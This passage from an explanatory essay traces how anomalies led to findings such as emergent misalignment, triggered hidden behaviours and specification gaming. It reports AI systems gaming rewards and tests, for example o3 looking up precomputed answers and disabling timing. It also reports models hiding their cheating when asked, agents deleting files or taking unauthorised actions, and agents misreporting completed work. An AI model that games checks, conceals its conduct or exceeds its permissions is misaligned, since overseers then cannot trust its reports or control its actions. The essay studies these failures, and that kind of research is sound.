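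The team then hid the effect by giving the Hitler examples a distinctive format and mixing them with ordinary examples, so that they made up 3% of the training data. The model behaved normally unless a question came in that format. Evans acknowledges that the group had to adjust the set-up to get the result. This is normal when researchers are trying to show that something is possible, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about how often the effect would occur by itself.

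The researchers explain the bird result much as they explain emergent misalignment. They say the model has read many texts by Victorians but none by anyone who writes like a Victorian only about birds. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, and that it would not let them predict what another small dataset will do.

The planned experiments also produced surprises. In one, the group trained a model to imitate various American presidents in response to numerical codes, then tested it on codes for presidents it had not been trained to imitate. Some runs failed, but in others accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching jump in the training loss. The researchers compare this to grokking and know of no similar case in a leading language model.

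### One group, several surprises

Betley, Sztyber-Betley and Evans worked on the emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and bird-name findings within a year. The three projects came from one group only in a loose sense, since Cloud and Le led the subliminal learning work as Anthropic fellows, but the overlap in researchers is hard to attribute to luck.

An experiment with 208 lines about birds costs little to run, and other people have since found more oddities, though by then they knew where to look. For example, Evans mentions a model that became slightly misaligned after it learned to recommend terrible films.

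The group's habits probably also matter. Its members train a model on something narrow, ask it about unrelated topics, and make strange answers the subject of their next project. They came across the bird names while investigating earlier anomalies. They also follow accidental findings with planned tests, without which the findings might have remained anecdotes. The Hitler data isolated one question that the insecure code experiments had left open, and the filtered numbers ruled out the easiest explanation for the results with evil numbers.

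Both explanations are probably true, but the published record can't show how much each contributes, because researchers have written so little about the datasets that produced nothing odd. The attempt to transmit a desire for wealth is one of the few failures anyone has mentioned, and it came up only because a reader asked.

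## Specification gaming first noticed as bugs

Unlike Evans's group, other researchers often treat a strange result as a bug, fix it and carry on with the original experiment. For decades this was the usual response to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective or score without doing what the designer wanted. Specification gaming became a research topic only when people started collecting these bugs.

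### The oscillator that picked up radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he tried to get 25 kHz (25,000 cycles a second) from ten transistors without one. An evolutionary algorithm chose the connections. It tried out a population of circuits on a real board, gave each a score called its fitness, and bred the next generation from the best ones with random changes. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) give the fitness of a circuit as

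fitness = a + k × (lowest f / highest f) × (25 − |25 − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency in kHz, and k a constant. The lowest and highest f come from 20 readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly right, and the ratio is 1 if the frequency stays constant. The first term rewards a strong output even if it is only noise. Layzell included it because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, which left evolution with nothing to improve.

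Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, showed that their output was weak and changed frequency rapidly. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The formula scores a signal the same way wherever it comes from. For example, a hypothetical circuit that relays a 24 kHz signal, with readings that vary by 10%, would get 0.9 × 24 = 21.6 out of a possible 25 from the frequency terms, before multiplying by k.

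Bird and Layzell thought this failure deserved a paper, but they were interested in the evolution of new senses, and the badly chosen score was incidental to their argument. In a simulation, the experimenter decides beforehand which signals exist, whereas these circuits had evolved to use one that nobody had provided. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor this way.

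### Ninety stories

Most such failures were never published. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures for anecdotes. They received 90 submissions and published 32. The table lists five in which a system gamed its score or test.

| Intended result | Score or test | What evolved | First sign of trouble |
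|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that jump | Greatest height reached by the block that started lowest | A tall pole with a heavy top, which toppled and swung its foot into the air | Scores nearly ten times better than before |
| A repaired computer program | Closeness of its output to correct answers stored in files | A program that deleted the files, which gave it and its rivals perfect scores | Many perfect scores at once |
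| Brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier | Low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot | A force so large that the simulator's number overflowed to zero | Near-perfect solutions almost immediately |
| Networks that learn which foods are poisonous | Reward for eating safe food and avoiding poison | Networks that alternated between eating and not eating, as the food and poison did | Good results from networks with almost no connections |
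| Organisms that cannot evolve to copy themselves faster | Removal of any mutant that beat its parent in a separate test | Organisms that stopped copying themselves when they received the test's inputs | Copying rates that started to rise again |

In the first three cases, the results were too good. The scores alone looked like success, but the researchers knew roughly how hard the problem was, so an easy solution made them suspicious. They had to inspect the solution to find out what was wrong.

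Fixing one loophole often exposed another. Peter Krcah, who bred the jumping creatures, first scored them on the height of their centre of gravity, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. His second score was meant to prevent this. Charles Ofria, who ran the last experiment in the table, tried to close the loophole in his by varying the test's inputs. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform these only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking each organism's ancestry and removing any that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well when it recognised a test.

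Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers all knew about such behaviour, yet it was "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". They attribute this to a feeling that surprise is too subjective for science, and to the convention of reporting only the final, successful experiments. The failures had also usually interfered with what the researchers were trying to study.

All five cases required a goal, because specification gaming means exploiting a set objective. A long list of such cases therefore cannot show that goal-directed research produces more surprises than exploration. The collection also includes an accident that favours exploration. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures by eye on Picbreeder, a website he had helped create, when the eyes of an alien face began to look like the wheels of a car. He went on to invent novelty search, an algorithm that has no objective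 and keeps the results that differ most from earlier ones.

### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, a reinforcement learning agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim of the game is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect success in the race, so it had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

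The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players' average.

To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose each target is worth 10 points and a boat that finishes the course in 60 seconds hits 30 of them.

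- Racing earns 30 × 10 = 300 points.
- A lap of the lagoon takes 5 seconds and earns 3 × 10 = 30 points, so 12 laps in the same 60 seconds earn 360.

In one minute, circling earns 360 points, 20% more than the 300 for racing. A 100-point bonus for finishing would raise the racing score to 400, but racing would be the better choice only if play stopped after a minute, because circling earns 720 points in two. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behavior earns more points, whether or not it is the race people wanted to see.

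DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards a goal. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, this means that

extra reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position),

where Φ might be the percentage of the course completed. A boat that moves from 40% to 45% gains 5, and loses 5 when it circles back, so a loop earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners paid out again on every lap.

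### The sign error

Clark and Amodei suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. By 2019, Amodei and others at OpenAI were training a language model with human feedback, and the training failed in new ways.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted a model that would continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Its prediction r became part of the reward:

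R = r − β × log(π/ρ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages text that the original model would have found very unlikely, which keeps the writing natural.

Then somebody reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That change would normally have produced gibberish, because it would also have rewarded the model for unnatural text. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out and the penalty still favoured natural language. The table shows the calculation for three invented continuations with β = 0.1.

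| Continuation | r | log(π/ρ) | Correct reward | Only the overall sign reversed | With the actual bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 1 | **1.9** | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Fluent but offensive | −3 | 2 | −3.2 | 3.2 | **2.8** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 40 | −5.0 | **5.0** | −3.0 |

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to write text that people would rate badly. The instructions had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any rater stop the run.

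This is a borderline case of gaming, because the model found no loophole and only followed a reward that the code had inverted. The same paper contains a clearer example, in which the team trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Human raters preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for the posts and 84% for the articles. Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying, looked into them, and saw that the models mostly copied whole sentences. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy, but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers suspected that some raters had also used copying as a quick way to check a summary. Even just taking the first three sentences of the text beat the models in both tests.

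*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a stranger example. One of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI used some of those models' answers to train new models, and several models ended up mentioning such creatures excessively.

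### How a list made a category

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, combined examples from several lists into one and published it with a post called *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Her definition of specification gaming covered reinforcement learning agents that exploit a reward and evolutionary algorithms that exploit a fitness function. She included only clear hacks, not solutions that were merely poor.

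This put the boat and the falling creatures in the same category, although they came from fields that used different terms. A researcher who saw similar behaviour could now recognise it as a known problem. The list was also fun to read, and the games site Kotaku covered it after Jim Crawford, developer of the puzzle series Frog Fractions, shared it on Twitter.

But a list like this can't show how common gaming is, because nobody reports the experiments in which the score worked as intended. It also can't show whether gaming is becoming more frequent. *Specification gaming examples in AI* notes that publicity brought in new submissions, so the list would have grown even if gaming had not become more frequent. People also share funny cases more than dull ones. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection and propose surveying researchers to find out how often surprises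 occur.

Collections of these stories are good evidence that something can happen, provided that the stories are true. In one famous story that is probably untrue, the army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. It seems to work perfectly until somebody notices that all the tanks were photographed in one kind of weather and the empty scenes in another, so the network has learned to recognise the weather instead.

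In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collects versions of the tank story going back to 1992. They differ on whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, whether the task was to find tanks or to tell American ones from Russian ones, and whether the network relied on the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. None leads to an original report. *Detecting Tanks*, an independent search, rules out a widely used set of images as the source because the story was already in print in 1992. That 1992 version called the story a "legend", but one of its authors left out the word when he retold it in a book the same year.

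Branwen thinks the story probably grew from a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about whether a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There was a real tank project at the time, but its researchers were already planning to remove differences in overall brightness from their images. People seem to have later retold Fredkin's question as something that had actually happened.

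The same thing has happened to a more recent experiment. In 2016 researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people could detect the flaw. A year later somebody described it as an accident. The tank story survived partly because it taught a sensible lesson, which gave people little reason to check it. One writer who repeated it in 1998 said that it might be apocryphal but that "it doesn't really matter". Accuracy does matter when such stories are used as evidence of how discoveries happen. The cases from Layzell, Lehman's contributors and OpenAI are much stronger evidence because the people who ran the experiments described them.

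### From accidents to rates

By 2025 specification gaming was interfering with attempts to measure what AI could do. METR, which tests models on software and AI research tasks, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some runs had impossibly high scores. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code looked up the answer that the scoring system had already calculated and disabled part of the timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

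METR then searched for other cases. It inspected runs with unusually high scores by hand, and where scores had a ceiling, it used another model to flag suspicious runs. It found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on a set of tasks called HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, perhaps because o3 could read all the scoring code there. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

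These counts may be far too low. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, inspecting high scores revealed three real cases and the monitoring model found four, but only two cases were found by both. If the methods were independent, a standard estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. The numbers are too small for a reliable estimate, and both methods could miss subtle cheating.

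The agent in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so it could not know what its designers wanted. Modern models can describe such wishes quite well. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat did not solve the problem. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and in 19 of 20 when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended, though the increase may be due to chance.

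Later evaluators built tests specifically for cheating, and their results depend heavily on how they look for it. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared three detection methods with human review on programming tasks. A language model acting as judge worked very well in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports on 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks. Similar earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs or 3.4% of successful runs, but here cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes under ordinary instructions. Removing those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. A strict prompt with explicit penalties cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

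In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on the same 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
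| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for two Google models differ almost eightfold, so the rate does not depend only on which company built the model. The figures also cover more than false scores. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Because every model faced the same scenarios, the comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates, which would change with different tasks.

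Models also differ in whether they admit to cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. In 2026 some agents also acted outside their evaluations. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* covers unauthorised actions that agents from both companies took online.

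### Had theorists already predicted this?

One could object that none of this was a discovery, since Goodhart's law was already familiar. Six months before the post about the boat, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) had discussed how agents might exploit their rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) deliberately included reward gaming in a set of simple environments for testing agents. Two standard agents did badly in the environments where the visible reward differed from the designer's real aim. *AI Safety Gridworlds* says this was "to be expected", since the agents weren't designed to handle such differences.

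The objection is right that researchers already knew rewards could go wrong. Karl Sims had seen the same kind of failure in 1994, when he rewarded simulated creatures for speed over the ground and they evolved into tall towers that fell over. In that respect, the boat was less of a discovery than grokking or emergent misalignment. But knowing the general principle did not help OpenAI see the flaw in a particular game. Amodei had just co-written a paper on the subject, and the company still assumed that the points would reflect performance in the race.

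Goodhart's law also didn't predict how specification gaming would change as AI improved. METR's results with o3 were evidence against the reasonable hope that gaming would fade once systems understood what people wanted, which early agents plainly did not. Later studies linked learned cheating to broader misalignment. No one could have predicted from Goodhart's law that in 2026 one leading model would cheat in fewer than 1% of runs and another in most of them.

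## How researchers notice and pursue anomalies

OpenAI's researchers did not foresee the circling boat, but they recognised the problem once they saw it. Louis Pasteur explained this kind of recognition by saying that "chance favors only the prepared mind", as worded in Wikipedia's *Role of chance in scientific discoveries*, which takes the quotation from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar.

The remark is hard to test as it stands, because we can call any discoverer "prepared" after the event. Narrower claims are easier to check:

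- Unexpected results are common, so getting one is rarely the lucky part.
- Researchers notice them because they had a definite expectation, or a control to compare the result with.
- They usually need repeated results, and often other people, to work out what a surprise means.
- The wrong preparation can hide a discovery.

In a well-known example, Robert Heath stimulated the brains of patients with schizophrenia, expecting them to become more alert. Some reported pleasure instead, but he concentrated on those who reported alertness and missed evidence of the brain's pleasure circuits.

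### Surprises in the laboratory

Dunbar tested the other claims by spending a year observing scientists in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university (*How scientists think*, 1997). He read drafts and grant proposals and interviewed the staff, but relied mainly on recordings of their weekly meetings, because the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed.

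*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, including Dunbar, 2004) has the fullest count. It covers 165 experiments discussed at 12 meetings, four at each of three laboratories.

| Results | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All results discussed | 417 | – |
| Contradicted a prediction | 223 | 53% of all results |
| Scientists first blamed the method | 196 | 88% of contradictions |
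| Scientists followed up | 154 | 69% of contradictions |
| Appeared again | 84 | 55% of those followed up |
| Scientists then offered a theoretical explanation | 51 | 61% of those that appeared again |

Surprises were therefore routine in laboratories pursuing specific questions, though most led to nothing important. These figures are shares of results, not of discoveries.

The scientists had good reason to suspect mistakes such as a wrong incubation temperature. They knew from experience that such errors were common, and 70 of the 154 contradictions they followed up did not appear again. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 12% of contradictions at first, compared with 61% of those that recurred. Part of that rise is due to selection, since many mistakes had dropped out by then. The laboratories did not follow up the other 69 contradictions, so they would have missed any discovery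 among them.

Dunbar told a conference that he never saw anyone propose a theory because of a single unexpected finding. According to Times Higher Education, he also thought scientists exaggerate the role of luck, because an unexpected result is "a direct product of the way they have conducted the experiment".

The fourth laboratory, which studied immunology, seems to have been less suspicious of unexpected findings. At four of its meetings, Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker counted 22 expected findings, 18 unexpected ones and 30 from exploratory experiments, where the scientists had made no prediction. The unexpected findings prompted 176 exchanges between members of the group, about ten per finding, while the expected ones prompted 23, about one per finding. The scientists made little attempt to explain the surprises away. Some of the contrast with the other laboratories may come from how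 the researchers classified results, since 8 of the 18 surprises agreed with the scientists' hypothesis and differed from expectations only in size or in some similar way.

The 30 exploratory findings make it harder to contrast exploration with pursuing a goal, because even a laboratory with a definite programme ran many of its experimental conditions just to see what would happen. But the researchers had made no predictions for those conditions, so the results could not contradict any.

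Dunbar found that scientists ignored a surprise when it came early in a project and contradicted only an assumption they had made to get the experiment working. They paid attention if it contradicted a central belief of the field, or if it came late in the project.

### What changes people's minds

Dunbar recorded one discovery as it happened. A postdoctoral researcher had expected one type of immune cell to go to the heart and another to the joints, but he found both types in both places. When the head of the laboratory asked how this had happened, the researcher did not know. The head then asked what the two types had in common, and the group worked out together that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and a different one starts the disease. Until then, everyone had assumed that a single mechanism did both.

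One week, one month, three months and nine months after the discovery, Dunbar asked the postdoctoral researcher how it had been made. The researcher never mentioned the analogies that had helped, or that the group had reasoned it out together. This is a strong reason to treat later accounts of grokking and adversarial examples with caution, even honest ones.

Groups work best when their members know different things, according to passages from Dunbar's 1995 work quoted on the blog xcorr. Scientists in groups with similar backgrounds tended to respond to a problem by adjusting temperatures and concentrations until something worked, while those in more varied groups could draw on more analogies. The variety was fairly modest, since only two of the 99 analogies Dunbar counted at 16 meetings came from outside biology. Because he studied four laboratories, he could not separate the effect of varied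 backgrounds from the laboratories' other differences.

*Experimental design heuristics for scientific discovery* (Baker and Dunbar, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of control that help researchers interpret unexpected results. A *baseline* control leaves out the ingredient under test, so an unexpected result there suggests that the hypothesis is wrong. A *known standard* control applies the same procedure to material whose answer is already known, so an unexpected result suggests that the procedure is faulty. Biologists used baseline controls to test hypotheses, and known standard controls when they were worried about error. Betley's secure-code model was a baseline control. In machine learning, a known standard might be a published result that the researcher's code should reproduce.

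Psychologists had conflicting evidence about how people treat surprises, as Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, notes. Many participants in experiments ignored evidence against their hypothesis, but other research found that people focus on whatever they did not expect. Fugelsang's team tested the role of repetition with 32 students, who judged whether a red pill made patients happy. The students first read a plausible mechanism, an implausible one or none, then saw 40 cases and gave a rating after every ten. The strength of the evidence was

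ΔP = P(happy after red pill) − P(happy after blue pill),

which was either 0.7 or 0.3. Students who had read an implausible mechanism at first gave strong evidence too little weight, but this bias had largely gone by the fortieth case. They were quicker to give up an effect they expected than to accept one they did not. Grokking and emergent misalignment were both effects that researchers had little reason to expect, so they were of the kind that people are slower to accept.

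Global Cognition describes another of Dunbar's experiments, in which students had to find out how some genes worked and got results that contradicted their first idea. Students who switched to trying to explain the strange results usually found the answer, but none of those who kept looking for support for their first idea did. The students chose their own strategy, so the better reasoners may have been more likely to switch.

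### Habits that help, and what they cost

Machine learning researchers can use most of these methods, but the costs differ because software repeats its mistakes exactly.

Reading raw outputs reveals details that an average score hides. A score can show that a model has become less aligned, but somebody has to read the answers to learn that it recommends expired medication. Reading 500 answers at 20 seconds each takes nearly three hours. People also see patterns in random material, as Shalizi warned about sets of images, so reading is better for suggesting an idea than for confirming it.

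Asking one question beyond the plan, as Betley's group did about human values, costs very little. But extra questions also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of giving a striking answer by luck, then 20 questions give at least one such answer with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The remedy is to repeat the striking question on fresh samples before building anything on it.

A baseline often means training another model, which can double the compute a small study needs. Comparing a result with a known standard can take almost no compute. For example, Karpathy's guide to training networks recommends checking the loss before training begins, which takes seconds. An untrained classifier with ten categories should give each a probability of about one in ten, so its loss should be close to −ln(1/10) = 2.30. If the loss starts at 9, something is probably wrong with the set-up.

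That check also requires a prediction. Writing down the expected result takes a minute or two and makes it harder for researchers to decide afterwards that they knew it all along. Betley's survey was designed to avoid this problem. But researchers who have made a prediction may repeat Heath's mistake of looking only for what they predicted.

A log of anomalies lets researchers compare events that are weeks apart, which matters if they need to see a pattern before they take a surprise seriously. It also preserves details that people can forget completely, as Dunbar's postdoctoral researcher did. Keeping a log takes little effort, but somebody has to reread it and act on it, which Szegedy was slow to do with his adversarial examples.

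The difference from biology matters most in replication. A biologist who repeats an experiment uses new cells and can set the incubator correctly the second time, but rerunning a faulty program reproduces the fault, even with a new random seed. A result that appears ten times may therefore still be a bug. For this reason, Dettmers's team looked for outlier features in models trained with three different software packages. Independent code provides much better evidence than repeated runs, but it may take days to write.

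The evidence for these habits comes mainly from successes. People who read thousands of outputs and find nothing rarely write about it, so it is unclear how much each habit raises the chance of a discovery.

### How much a cheap check saves

Researchers cannot investigate every oddity thoroughly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group sees 100 odd results, of which 90 are bugs and 10 are real. A one-hour check exposes 80 of the bugs and never rejects a real finding. Each of the remaining 20 results takes two eight-hour days to settle. The cost per real finding is

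(number checked × hours per check + number investigated × hours per investigation) / real findings.

| Policy | Total hours | Real findings | Hours per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate all 100 fully | 100 × 16 = 1,600 | 10 | 160 |
| Check all 100, then investigate 20 | 100 × 1 + 20 × 16 = 420 | 10 | 42 |
| The same, but the check wrongly rejects 2 real findings | 100 × 1 + 18 × 16 = 388 | 8 | 48.5 |
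| Assume that everything is a bug | 0 | 0 | – |

The check cuts the time spent per finding by almost three quarters. It also raises the chance that an anomaly that passes is real from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, which makes a two-day investigation reasonable. Even a poor check can save time overall, because checking takes 100 hours in total and each bug it catches saves 16, so it needs to catch only seven.

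The result depends heavily on how common real findings are. If only 1 of the 100 is real and the check catches the same proportion of bugs, 12 results remain and identifying the real one takes 100 + 12 × 16 = 292 hours. A group might still go ahead if the finding could reveal a dangerous flaw in a model that people use.

An error in the third row is also easy to overlook, because the group saves 32 hours and never learns that it has thrown away two discoveries. *Triage-PiEvo* (2026), which proposes such a system for AI research agents, treats the source of every anomaly as uncertain and weighs the harm of wrongly revising a theory against the harm of missing a real mechanism.

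A good quick check tests for common faults first. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tests AI agents with a script that downloads an outdated dataset. The file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, does not match the expected one. Comparing the two hashes takes moments and can prevent an expensive training run on outdated data.

### How anomalies get lost

A surprising result may not lead to a discovery if researchers have nothing to compare it with. This is one reason Karpathy's overlong training run did not lead him to grokking.

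Automatic rules discard other anomalies before anyone sees them. The 48-hour limit on Barry Marshall's culture plates was one such rule. Another is the usual practice of stopping a training run when the test loss rises, which would have hidden grokking. Betley's team had a good reason to exclude incoherent answers, but a filter like that would also remove a strange new behaviour that looked like gibberish. Researchers can reduce this risk with little effort by reading a random sample of what a filter rejects.

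Optimizing for a single target can also filter out anomalies. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a system rewarded for agreement between simulation and experiment. If a material performs much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, the system may discard it, even though the mismatch could show how to improve the simulation.

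Deadlines and funding add to this pressure. The Scientist's *Can Science Still Afford Serendipity* reports that researchers think surprises become breakthroughs when people have the flexibility to pursue them, and warns that budget cuts and rigid timelines threaten that flexibility. This supports leaving some slack in a research plan, which the goal-directed view also allows, but it does not show that the plan itself was a mistake.

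### Do AI agents report what they did not expect?

AI agents can now plan an analysis, run it and write the report, so an agent may be the only one to see an odd result. Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents often fail to act on such results, though much of it concerns models that are no longer the best available.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the records they examined, an agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In only 26%, an agent revised a belief because a test had contradicted it. Some tasks only required following a known procedure, so agents may have had little to revise, but they still ignored evidence in 60% of the records from tasks that required testing hypotheses. The three models were from 2025 or earlier, and one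 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also classified the reasoning steps for the analysis.

In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) planted false results in simulated research projects based on 30 neuroscience papers. Models from 2025 could request a repeat of any study. When Cui showed them the false results separately and asked whether the results were valid, many models did little better than guessing. During a project, their detection rate could fall even lower. Cui attributes this to the demands of keeping a long story coherent, which make models less likely to doubt a result. The test is harsh, however, because the models saw only a written summary of each result, whereas Dunbar's biologists could examine the incubator.

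A stronger test is to change the data and see whether the conclusion changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents biological datasets in which the evidence for the right answer was intact, missing or reversed. On 18 questions, agents based on Claude models were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. They met a stricter standard in only 41% of cases, which required them to answer correctly from the original data, change their answer or give a warning when the evidence was missing, and reach the opposite conclusion when it was reversed.

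In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 and asked the agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing, then chose it anyway as "the only option left". The multiple-choice format partly excuses this, but agents also often kept the original answer when reversed data offered a clear alternative. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents evidently could read the data, but their prior knowledge competed with it, much as Heath's expectations competed with his patients' reports.

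An agent's reluctance to trust data that contradict a textbook is reasonable in itself. A biologist would also suspect the data first, as Dunbar's scientists did in 88% of cases. But those scientists followed up most of their contradictions, whereas an agent that gives the textbook answer without mentioning the contradiction gives nobody else a reason to investigate it.

Reports can leave out anomalies that the experiments recorded. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a report that gave an error rate as 34% when it should have been 43%. Only five of nine AI auditors caught the mistake, because the correct figure was buried in a notebook's output. Another report left out a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the omission. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), an agent never scheduled four of the planned experiments, but its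 checking program still reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete because it checked only the runs on its list.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews similar evidence, including a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It notes that these judgements come almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single AI judge, with little claim-by-claim checking against independent human labels. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, although the direction of the evidence is clear.

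Better procedures may help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent working from a plan spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. A protocol that linked each change of belief to evidence produced a record that people could follow. Ríos-García and colleagues are more pessimistic about such additions. Of the variation in performance that their analysis could account for, the software around a model explained only 1.5%, while the model's reasoning ability explained 41.4%. However, they tested only two fairly standard designs, so their result does not rule out that a design built to deal with anomalies would help.

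*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends that people who use many agents set aside part of the budget for checking results as they appear, and state which claims nobody has reviewed. But checking achieves little if the agents don't act on the problems it reveals. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and told them to get AI reviews of their drafts. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the papers' original authors later found when they rejected both attempts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they kept working on unpromising approaches. They also presented negative results as substantive findings when the tests were too small.

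## Whether others would soon have found the same things

Overlooking an anomaly does little harm if somebody else notices it a month later. The inevitability view holds that somebody else usually does notice it soon, so a lucky finder only makes the discovery happen earlier. Sociologists have argued for versions of this view for a century, and a 2026 study of more than 750 major discoveries extended it to serendipitous ones.

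### Merton's multiples

Robert K. Merton used the word "multiples" for discoveries that several scientists make independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them in 1922. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that such cases suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators are paying attention to the problem.

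He had gone further in 1961, in a passage that the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. He proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are therefore the ones that need special explanation. Much of what Henry Cavendish discovered, for example, was still unknown when he died, and other people discovered it again. Merton still had a place for genius, because he thought a great scientist makes discoveries that it would eventually have taken many lesser scientists to make between them.

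Merton's argument is hard to apply to unplanned findings because his second condition requires researchers to be paying attention to the problem, and they can't pay attention to a problem that nobody has thought of. For example, researchers weren't competing to find out whether training a chatbot on insecure code would make it praise Hitler. By contrast, Pievani notes in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* that in many of the cases where a discovery seemed to be "in the air", such as the structure of DNA, researchers were racing to solve a defined problem.

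"Inevitable" also depends on numbers that historians rarely have. As Merton pointed out, we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each group working in an area has a 10% chance of making a certain discovery in a given year. The chance that at least one of N groups makes it is

1 − 0.9ᴺ,

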